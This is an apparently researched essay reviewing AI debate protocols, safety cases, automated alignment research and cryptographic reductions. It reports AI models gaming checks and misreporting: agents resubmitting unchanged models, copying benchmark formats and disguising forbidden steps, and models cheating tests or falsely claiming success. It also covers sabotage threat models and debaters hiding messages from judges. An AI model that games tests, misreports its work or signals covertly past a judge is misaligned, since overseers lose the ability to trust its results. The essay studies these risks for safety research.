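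The evidence comes from one set of physics problems, and according to a reply in the discussion of the post, the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The evidence still changed the researchers' expectations. They had hoped that debate could verify any answer supported by an argument humans could understand, however long. They now thought it could verify only arguments that are small enough to search, or robust enough that a few flaws would not make them wrong. An expert often has good reason to be 90% confident of something without being able to lay out a case that a layperson could check step by step.

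### Estimating where the error is

One response is to give up on very long arguments. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed rules under which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing power. But the debaters have to write out the full argument in enough detail for a human to judge any part of it.

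Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead changed what the opponent has to do. In the version that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, published after correcting an error, a debate runs as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for which subclaims are true.
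3. Alice picks one subclaim to examine and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach something simple enough for a human to judge.

In each round, Alice earns more reward the more Bob's new estimates differ from his earlier one, provided she predicted the direction of the difference. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses reward to Bob. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

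Bob no longer has to find the error in an obfuscated argument. He can say that exactly one of the 100 subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and the whole argument no chance. If Alice doesn't know where the error is either, she can't expect to gain by disputing these numbers. Suppose she says that 99% is too low for some subclaim. She gains 0.01 if the subclaim is true, which happens 99% of the time, and loses 0.99 if it is false, which happens 1% of the time, so her average gain is zero.

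### What stability means

The same tactic can defeat an honest Alice. Suppose her 100 subclaims are the steps of a correct proof, and Bob falsely says that one of them is wrong. Each of his estimates is off by only 0.01, so she gains almost nothing by picking one, even though his verdict on the whole proof is completely wrong. The protocol can't distinguish this case from the previous one, and it rejects the proof.

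Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest argument only if it is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds do. With 90 studies, 60 are positive, and 15 of those, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to destroy the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together.

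To deny that most studies support the drug, Bob has to say that, on average, at least a quarter of the positive studies are wrong. At least one of his estimates is then off by 25 percentage points or more, and Alice can penalize him for it. In the proof, every step is essential, so ρ is 100 and Bob needs to lower each estimate by only one point to deny the conclusion.

The main theorem gives a lower and an upper bound on Alice's average payoff. If her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim in it correctly, she can guarantee herself an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, so lying lowers her payoff. The upper bound doesn't require stability, so an unstable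 argument makes the protocol less useful without letting Alice gain by lying.

The guaranteed payoff can be tiny. If the most Alice can win in the last round is 1, then with three levels the guaranteed payoff is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and one in 100 million when ρ is 100. The smaller the payoff, the more debates it takes before training can detect that honesty is rewarded. The protocol improves on random challenges only if ρ is well below the number of subclaims in each round. But the theorem's bound on Bob's computation grows more than eightfold with every subclaim added to a round, so designers can't just put a hundred into each. The bound is only an upper limit, and a Bob that needs less computation may exist.

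It is also unclear whether training would find a suitable Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a good estimator of moderate size exists, but their proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step. They say nobody could run it, because getting those answers would take exponential computing power. In the discussion of the 2025 post, Irving adds that Bob must have access to roughly the same knowledge as Alice. If she is a much stronger model, or a very different one, she may be able to hide flaws from him.

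### How much did the result change?

Beth Barnes was impressed by the technical work, but commented under the 2025 post that it shouldn't substantially change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for such methods. She also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving replied that he agreed. In a later comment, Barnes explained that her 2020 question was how to distinguish sound arguments from obfuscated ones. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated will always protect a protocol, and she thinks the paper's protocol doesn't solve the original examples.

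Barnes is right that her question remains open for delicate arguments such as long proofs. But besides ignoring suspicious arguments, the protocol lets an honest debater win with a stable one, and it identifies stability as the property researchers should look for. Its value depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes allows that obfuscation may be rare in practice, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

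According to the 2026 revision, an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem. The old definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim given the others, whereas the corrected one uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the project, found and fixed the error. The protocol mitigates the problem "under certain stability assumptions", according to the abstract, which is accurate, though the title hasn't changed.

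Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and use debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They call it an optimistic hope that all the questions people care about would fall into one of these two groups.

### What the judge still has to supply

None of this establishes how often the human can be wrong without debate failing. The theorem defines the correct answer as the one that human judgement would support if somebody checked the whole argument. If people share a false belief, a debate that faithfully reproduces their judgement gives the wrong answer.

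Charlie Steiner raised the problem of systematic bias in a comment on the 2025 post. If people always rate gloomy claims as improbable and cheerful ones as probable, Alice can word the subclaims she chooses to exploit that bias. Irving replied that a large enough bias would spoil even an ideal, slower debate in which a human examines every branch of the argument. He called this a big issue and pointed to possible protocols that would tolerate some kinds of systematic error.

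The judge may also have to decide whether an argument is stable. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that, under the earlier definition, stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. Somebody then has to know that the evidence is independent, and they ask whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim could tell. For example, three newspaper reports may look independent when they all rely on the same press release.

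Debate still makes the judge's job much easier in favourable cases. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns the wrong value, the first AI traces the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to which version of a software library is running. A human can look that up without understanding the rest of the program. But if the dispute comes down to whether an experiment is worth running or a risk is acceptable, the difficulty has only moved, since people may be as unreliable about that as about the original question.

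### What experiments with judges have found

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) summarises the experiments up to 2024. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, such as a text that only the debaters could read. This improvement had not carried over to experiments where the debaters had little or no extra information. Those experiments are closer to the intended use, in which an AI and its overseer may see the same facts but the AI reasons about them better.

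Most of these experiments also used a single reading-comprehension dataset and short, simple debates, so they hardly tested obfuscation. In the 2025 discussion, Irving said that later experiments had been too underpowered to detect it. Barnes wants well-trained judges who engage with the material in depth, and a test of whether debate gets the right answer "with very high reliability". Many experiments test only whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. A rise in accuracy from 60% to 75% would easily meet that standard, but a quarter of the answers would still be wrong, which a debater could exploit.

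Training models against a judge risks teaching them to exploit the judge. *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, a research update from July 2026, reports in its title that reinforcement learning on debate games made proposals more accurate and also led to this exploitation.

### A safety case with the gaps marked

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute set out what else debate would need to support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Their safety case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre that its developers regularly reset. The table lists the main components the argument relies on.

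| Component | Why the argument needs it | What supports it so far |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration guarantees | A model could deliberately avoid trying some winning arguments, so that training never reinforces them | A list of early ideas |
| A protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments | Otherwise a dishonest debater can win or force a draw | Prover-estimator debate, with no evidence yet that the relevant questions have stable arguments |
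| Good human input | Debate reproduces errors that judges make systematically | A plan for trial debates in subjects where researchers can check the answers |
| Online training | The agent may behave differently once it is in use | A simple argument, which works only if a few errors can't do much harm |

Human judges are too slow to decide every debate, so the plan is to train a model that imitates them. The component called "good human input" therefore needs people without serious systematic errors, a model that copies them accurately, and some assurance that this model doesn't collude with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues expect human input to be among the hardest parts of the case. They note that accuracy in mathematics, where researchers can check the judge against known answers, may not carry over to questions they can't check. No one knows what level of systematic error would be low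 enough.

Online training means continuing to run debates on the agent's actions, and retraining the agent on the results, while it is in use. This limits how often the agent errs, but not how serious each error is. If the agent takes 10,000 actions before a reset and 0.1% of them are bad, it takes ten bad actions. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the agent would choose those ten to do as much damage as possible. The case therefore holds only if sabotage requires more than ten bad actions, and a single one might be enough in a system that controls a power grid.

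The paper's diagram leaves the box for evidence about stability blank, and the paper concludes that the argument is not strong with current techniques. It is unusually clear about where the difficulties have moved. Exploration guarantees and reliable human input may each be very hard to get, but researchers can work on them separately, and failure in either would show that the case doesn't hold.

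### A correct verdict can still mislead

Even a judge who always picks the right winner learns other things from a debate, and a debater can choose what those things are. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so wins. This debater could show it in many ways, but picks evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms a view about who is to blame, which nobody debated. The paper cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues as showing that language models can manipulate beliefs in this way without making directly false claims.

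Holland and colleagues calculate how much hidden information a debater can send in a version of doubly-efficient debate. In every round, the debater reports a probability and shifts it slightly up or down to signal a hidden message. If the shift is small enough, the opponent has no grounds to object, and the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. But the information that the transcript reveals about the message grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the shift.

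The leak is slow in this model. Even for the least sensitive computations it covers, the theorem guarantees safety only for shifts below 1/2,400, and shifts of that size would take on the order of six million rounds to reveal most of the message. Human debates are far shorter. But a debater who writes in ordinary language can choose examples, emphasis and order, which gives far more room to convey a message than adjusting a probability in the fourth decimal place. The theorem measures what someone could infer from the transcript, and doesn't show that a human judge would believe the message.

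Holland and colleagues partly fix this by letting the opponent also object to a persistent drift across many rounds. By their formula, a window of 256 rounds is long enough to catch a steady shift of 1/2,400. A debater who shifts its reports by that much then wins at most one debate in 150, while one who reports honestly still wins at least three in five. Longer windows catch smaller shifts but give the judge more to check.

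## If AI systems do the alignment research, who checks it?

The agent in Buhl and colleagues' safety case does research inside an AI company. Laboratories also want such agents to work on alignment. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, set out this plan in 2022 in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He argued that people today might not be able to solve alignment once and for all, but could perhaps build an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning its successors.

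In July 2023 OpenAI gave the plan a four-year deadline and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023) describes the plan's two steps: work out how to build a trustworthy AI researcher that is about as good at alignment as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Parts of this are now under way. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which AI agents audit other models for bad behaviour. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two more recent examples from AI research in general. Anthropic published an essay called "When AI Builds Itself" in June 2026, and a month later OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller one, saving its researchers several weeks.

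*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes the plan as a chain. People first confirm that Agent 0 is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. Agent 0 then helps them gather evidence about Agent 1, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence, with people doing less of the work each time. Each step ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is safe. If each assessment had a 3% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous agent, and these errors were independent, a chain of ten assessments would have a 26% chance of containing at least one such error.

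The plan's given component is somebody's ability to tell a correct alignment result from a convincing wrong one.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Leike argued in 2022 that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it, especially with help from AI. A lot of intellectual work is easier to check than to do, from sudokus to mathematical proofs.

In the discussion under his post, Leike separated two versions of the claim. The strong version is that people can tell all good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Rejecting some good ones matters less, since an AI can produce more. If the strong version were true, training an AI on human approval would in principle be enough to build the first automated alignment researcher. Leike thinks it is probably false, although he isn't sure it will be false for the earliest systems that can do useful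 alignment work. The weak version is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them, and he is fairly optimistic about that.

The weak version only compares two tasks, so it can be true even if the easier task is still too hard to do reliably. Two participants in the discussion argued about this using cryptography as an example. One thought it obvious that recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one. The other brought up AES, a widely used cipher, and guessed that designing it took roughly a tenth of the effort people had already spent learning which attacks a cipher must withstand. There is still no proof that AES is secure. If alignment is similar, most of the work lies in learning how to check, which the plan assumes we can already do.

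### Counting the proposals that look right

Another participant illustrated the problem with invented numbers. In this example, 2²⁰⁰ of the possible proposals that fit into 10,000 bits of text look promising to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. A promising proposal picked at random is then correct with probability 2¹⁰⁰ / 2²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Even if an expert who studied each proposal for five years could narrow the promising ones to 2¹⁵⁰, one picked at random from those would have only about a one in 10¹⁵ chance of being correct.

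The reply is that nobody draws proposals at random. People who are trying to find the truth consider only a tiny fraction of the 2²⁰⁰ promising proposals, and correct ones are far more common in that fraction than among the rest. Applied to human authors, the same counting argument would imply that practically every alignment paper that has ever impressed a reviewer is wrong. It also gives nearly the same answer for any reviewer who isn't perfect, although the reviewer's skill is surely what matters most.

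This reply is right, but it means that the reviewer is relying on the author's honesty as well as on the text. A human colleague makes honest mistakes, and has no particular talent for making ones that reviewers miss. An AI trained on reviewers' approval might acquire that talent. Suppose half of an AI's results are correct, and reviewers accept 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 90% of the accepted results are correct. If training on approval makes the wrong results more convincing, so that reviewers accept 80% of them and still accept 90% of the correct ones, only 53% of the accepted results are correct. Meanwhile the acceptance rate has risen from 50% to 85%, which would make the AI seem like a much better researcher.

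### When benchmarks do the checking

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested automated research on problems where checking is comparatively easy. They picked ten known failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy (deferring to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying harmful requests that use a jailbreak. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

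For each of three to five benchmarks, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed, and the method's score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 27%. This scoring pushes the agents towards changes in behaviour that show up on every test.

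The agents improved the score on all ten failures, and their top method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and did better than the baseline in nearly all the Petri audits. But when agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the results depend heavily on how good the tests are.

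For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The people had one attempt each and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and warn that the highest of many noisy scores is biased upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average.

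A monitor also caught the agents cheating, with 39 cases among 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden step. None of these became a reported method. However, Claude Opus 4.8, the same model the agents ran on, confirmed which cases counted as cheating, so the 2.4% excludes any cheating that model would fail to recognise.

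Nobody in this experiment knew the best training method, but people had already decided what would count as a better model, and the checking relied on that. No such standard is available for the questions that matter most. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure nobody has seen yet has no benchmark, so the agents have nothing to optimise. They add that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, claimed that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The current version drops "reliably" from the title and refers only to evaluations specified beforehand. The new wording is more accurate, because fallible humans chose the benchmarks and language models grade some of the answers.

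Another experiment comes closer to what the laboratories have in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% in Petri audits, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the comparison favours Sonnet, because it was optimising the same kind of audit score used to measure its success, while the released model's training presumably had wider aims.

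### When the original authors do the checking

Kirgis and colleagues relied on human judgment instead of a score. They gave an agent the central research question from each of two unpublished conference papers, then had original authors grade the results. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how much people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model built for tabular data receives data of an unexpected kind. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus additional credit for running experiments.

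The agents handled all the engineering except for one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals, found that none worked and argued that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

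The agents also had AI review their drafts. Their own reviewing subagent never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed fatal objections alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One external AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues see signs that AI systems may judge research better than they produce it, which would support Leike's weak version. They add that they can't establish this from two bad papers, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as discerning.

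There was no answer key this time. The graders could judge the work in depth because they had spent months on the same questions and had results of their own. Kirgis and colleagues note that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and that two papers is a very small sample. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways, but newer models may do better, and tests of them are planned. The dependence on graders who have already done the research is harder to remove, because no such graders will exist if people give an AI a question about aligning superintelligence that they can't answer themselves.

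### Carlsmith's case for a real chance

In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sets the goal of building an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that this can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify. This doesn't show that it would be easier. Carlsmith thinks it is much easier, but accepts that others may dispute that.

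He distinguishes checking an output from checking the process that produced it. Scientists normally do both, since someone who reads a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. For an AI, evidence about the process has to come from elsewhere. Researchers can study how its behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't, or try to interpret its internal workings.

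How well people can check outputs depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith calls some work "number go up" because a clear metric measures success, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Much alignment research is more like ordinary science, where people have to interpret experiments but can test their interpretations with further ones. He is fairly optimistic about both. He worries most about conceptual research, such as developing threat models or criticising proposals that nobody can test yet. The main way to evaluate this work is to think and argue about it, and people have a poor record of settling disagreements that way, as philosophy and futurism show.

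Carlsmith's strategy is to automate the empirical work first, then use a lot of it to improve the methods for checking the rest. For example, thousands of automated experiments could show which forms of AI assistance help people evaluate arguments. The strategy would be circular if building a trustworthy AI researcher first required conceptual advances that only such a researcher could make. Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that it doesn't. In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he adds that ordinary science also needs some conceptual thinking, so companies will have commercial reasons to make AI good at it.

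The optimists' best argument is that people would have AI help when checking a superintelligence's work. Leike said in 2023 that he didn't know how to align a superintelligence, but that aligning the next generation of models was a substantially easier problem. Each generation also adds AI labour for checking. If the steps between generations are small enough, the checkers may never fall far behind.

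Carlsmith concludes there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, though he thinks failure is worryingly plausible. Scheming AI systems could sabotage the work, in which case people could use only results they can check very robustly. He also warns that there may not be enough time, data or effort, even if all the checks work.

### Mistakes without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that the plan could end in disaster even if the AIs doing the research aren't scheming. In their scenario, the AIs make mistakes that neither they nor their reviewers notice, and people confidently deploy a dangerous system.

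The argument depends on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a test shows about a system more capable than any tested so far. Nobody can put that system in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so researchers use stand-ins such as honesty tests and then judge how relevant the results are.

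Another is combining evidence from several studies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next agent is initially thought as likely to be scheming as not, and that ten studies then find no scheming. Each study would always clear an agent that isn't scheming, but has a 50% chance of clearing one that is. If the studies are independent, the chance that the agent is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same method, and there is a 10% chance this method can't detect scheming at all, the chance that the agent is scheming is about 9%, even though none of the studies contains an error. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when copies of one model write all the studies, because the copies share training data and blind spots.

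Human researchers make errors too, and science has usually corrected them eventually. Physicists believed for decades that an ether carried light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't count on this, because an overoptimistic assessment may be exposed only when a misaligned system is deployed. They also expect AI errors to be harder to spot, partly because training on human approval leaves in place the errors that people miss.

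Current models give some support to this worry. On coding tasks impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These cases show that such errors are possible, but they are weak evidence of how often the errors would get past a careful review. Researchers could count them only because they knew the tasks were impossible, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

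### Where expert judgement remains

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than their titles suggest. Both expect empirical work with clear feedback to go well, and both think the danger lies in judgements that no experiment can settle in time. They differ mainly on how much success in the empirical work will help with those judgements.

| Part of the research | Best available check | What experts still have to judge |
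|---|---|---|
| Writing and running experiments | Others can rerun the code | Whether the experiment was worth running |
| Reducing a known failure | Benchmarks that the AI researcher hasn't seen | Whether the benchmarks capture the failure |
| Interpreting a result | Predictions and further experiments | Whether it will hold for a more capable model |
| Finding failures that nobody has described | None until someone finds an example | Where to look and when to stop |
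| Deciding that the next model is safe | None that is safe to run in advance | How relevant the evidence is and how much of it overlaps |

For the first two rows, the plan removes a real difficulty, because AI can now do work that used to take up researchers' time and people can tell whether it succeeded. For the last two, it moves the difficulty to the experts, who would need much of the understanding of alignment that the AI was supposed to provide. The third row could belong to either group. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this with finished research projects whose results came out after a model's training data ends. Non-experts would try to reach the right conclusions with the model's help, and researchers who know the results could count how often the non-experts accepted a convincing wrong answer.

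## When is moving a difficulty real progress?

Cryptographers can rarely prove outright that a code is unbreakable. Instead, they prove that anyone who broke it could also solve another problem that people believe to be very hard. A proof that solving one problem would also solve another is called a reduction. Governments and businesses have relied on some of these reductions for decades, so we know fairly well which ones were worth making.

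Reducing claim A to claim B means showing that B implies A. B then can't be more probable than A, so anyone who assumes B has assumed at least as much as they wanted to show. The reduction is therefore progress only if people know more about B than about A, or can do more about it.

In a famous 1972 result in complexity theory, Richard Karp used reductions to show that a fast method for any one of 21 problems, including graph colouring and packing a knapsack, would give a fast method for all of them. This made none of the problems easier, but someone who fails to find a fast method for packing knapsacks now has evidence that graph colouring is hard too.

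### A better time and place

Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that one cipher, the one-time pad, gives perfect secrecy, meaning an eavesdropper learns nothing about a message's content, however much computing power she has. To encrypt a letter, the sender shifts it along the alphabet by a random secret number from 0 to 25. An eavesdropper who sees a Q can't rule out any letter, because each of the 26 shifts would mean a different original letter. If there were only 13 possible shifts, she could rule out half the alphabet. Each letter therefore needs its own random shift, and Shannon showed that no perfectly secret cipher can use less key, so anyone who wants to send a gigabyte in perfect secrecy must first deliver a gigabyte of secret key.

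Moving a difficulty can be progress for one user and not for another. A one-time pad needs a secret key as long as the message, so there is just as much to deliver secretly. But a trusted courier can carry the key months earlier, and the message can then go out as soon as someone needs to send it. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 worked this way, with embassies delivering the key tapes. The pad is useless for a shop and a customer who have never met.

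In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Users can replace a stolen key in seconds, but if they relied on a secret machine design and it leaked, they would have to replace every machine. A modern cipher such as AES protects gigabytes of data with a 128-bit key, the size of 16 typed characters. Unlike the one-time pad, it depends on the assumption that nobody knows a shortcut much faster than trying the keys one by one. An open design lets outsiders look for such a shortcut. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, Naor traces this principle of public evaluation to Kerckhoffs, but adds that cryptographers have practised it in earnest only since the 1970s. Carey's small, verifiable shutdown module applies a similar idea to an off switch.

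### A problem that many people have attacked

Michael Rabin published a public-key scheme in 1979 that encrypts a number by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by N, the product of two secret primes. The owner, who knows the primes, can recover the square root. Rabin proved that anyone else who can do this can also factor N.

In the proof's procedure for N = 77, Alice picks 10, squares it, divides by 77 and gives the remainder, 23, to someone who claims he can break the scheme. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The codebreaker can't know which of them Alice picked. If he answers 32, she subtracts 10 to get 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77. If he answers 45, she gets 35, which shares the factor 7. The answers 10 and 67 don't reveal a factor, so she tries again with a new number. Each attempt works half the time, so the chance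 that ten in a row fail is less than one in a thousand.

Breaking this scheme is provably about as hard as factoring, a problem mathematicians have worked on for centuries. For a new cipher without such a proof, the only evidence of security is that the few people who have studied it haven't broken it.

However, the proof covers only an eavesdropper who sees nothing but encrypted messages. An attacker who can get the owner to decrypt numbers the attacker chooses can use the owner's answers in place of the codebreaker's and follow the steps of the proof to factor N. The long record on factoring doesn't guarantee security either. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor quickly, and governments have begun to replace systems that depend on factoring, although no one has built such a computer yet.

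### Assumptions too close to the conclusion

Naor tells a story about two cryptographers, Alice and Bob. Alice has designed a new signature scheme, a way of proving who wrote a message, and Bob asks what assumption it relies on. She assumes that someone who has seen many signed messages still can't produce a signature for a new one. Bob should ask whether this is weaker than assuming the scheme is secure.

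Koblitz and Menezes (2010), in *The brave new world of bodacious assumptions in cryptography*, write that newcomers would expect security proofs to rest on a small set of natural, well-studied problems. Instead, they find "ornate and bizarre" problems that someone has simply assumed to be hard. Cryptographers who are committed to proofs share some of this concern. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, argue that a scheme offers no guarantees without a proof of security, but that a proof is only as good as its assumptions. They worry that some of the newer assumptions are hard to separate from the schemes that use them.

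Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another look at "provable security"*, argued that the theorem-and-proof style often has limited relevance to security and produces misleading papers. This criticism met strong resistance. The journal printed an *Editor's Note* (2007) that classed the paper as a position paper and reported that some cryptographers thought it unsuitable for publication there. Katz (2007), in *The Koblitz Controversy*, granted that the earlier papers had some valid points but rejected their conclusions and tone.

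The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, accept Katz's point that it would be snobbery to reject proofs in cryptography because they fall short of the standards of pure mathematics. Writing such proofs makes authors be precise, and the proofs rule out categories of attack, so testers can concentrate on the rest. But attackers can also read the proofs and learn which attacks to avoid.

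Naor proposes ranking assumptions by how easily someone could show that they are false. The assumption that factoring is hard ranks well because anyone can publish a suitable number to factor, and anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors and testing that both are prime. Some assumptions allow no such challenge, such as the assumption that any program able to produce a certain pair of numbers must in effect "know" the secret exponent that links them. To refute it, a critic would need to present such a program and show that no method could extract the exponent from it. Naor thinks a security proof is interesting if it bases a system whose security can't be efficiently tested in this way on an assumption that can be.

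### Smaller minds

Philosophers of mind have had the same argument about explanations. If someone explains vision by a homunculus, a little man in the head who watches a screen, then the little man's vision needs explaining too. Daniel Dennett argued in the 1970s that such explanations make progress if they divide the work among a team of homunculi, each less intelligent than the whole person, and then divide each member's work among still simpler homunculi, until the jobs are so simple that a machine could do them.

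The debate about counting primes passes Dennett's test because every split leaves a smaller claim. The plan to automate alignment research doesn't obviously pass, because the question of whether the next agent is safe doesn't get simpler from one agent to the next.

### Five criteria

These cases suggest five ways in which a new problem can be easier than the old one:

- It is smaller. People could supply the new component without already having most of what the proposal promised. A 128-bit key meets this criterion, but Alice's assumption doesn't.
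- It is better studied. Many people with a reason to solve or break it have tried in public, so others can judge how hard it is.
- It is testable in advance. If the component is faulty, someone can demonstrate this before anybody relies on it.
- It is replaceable. People would notice a failure and could put in something else before serious harm was done.
- It is less exposed to the system's own optimisation. The system gains little from finding cases in which the component fails, or has no way of reaching them.

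A proposal needn't meet all five criteria. The one-time pad fails the size criterion but still served two governments well. Meeting just one criterion isn't always enough, though. Alice could publish a challenge for her signature scheme, but it would be poor evidence if nobody had yet tried to win it.

Exposure is the easiest to overlook, because a component can look sound for years until someone tries to exploit it. Koblitz and Menezes describe an example from Bluetooth. When two devices pair, they exchange points on a curve and use them to compute a shared key. The owner then compares six-digit numbers on the two displays to check that nobody tampered with the exchange. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a security proof for this procedure. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann broke the procedure by changing the second coordinate of both points to zero. The displays still matched because the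 devices calculated the six digits from only the first coordinates. A quarter of the time, both devices computed a key of zero, which the attacker also knew.

Lindell had treated each point as a single abstract object, so in his version the six digits depended on the whole point and would almost always have exposed the change. A random error in the second coordinate would most likely have given the devices different keys and kept them from connecting. The simplification mattered only when someone searched for the harmful value. A capable planner can exploit a slightly wrong reward function in the same way.

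### Soares's complaint

Alignment researchers disagree about which proposals make this sort of progress. In the 2022 review of research plans mentioned earlier, Soares argued that most of them fail to address what he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point a system's abilities will start to work far beyond the situations it was trained on, but its alignment won't. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced humans clever enough to invent birth control.

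One of Soares's examples is training AI systems to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. He objects that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system aimed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds. Truthfulness is a more complicated goal, because it involves what the operators believe and what counts as misleading them, while diamond is just carbon atoms in a particular lattice. In his view, the plan amounts to wishing that the hard problem were already solved.

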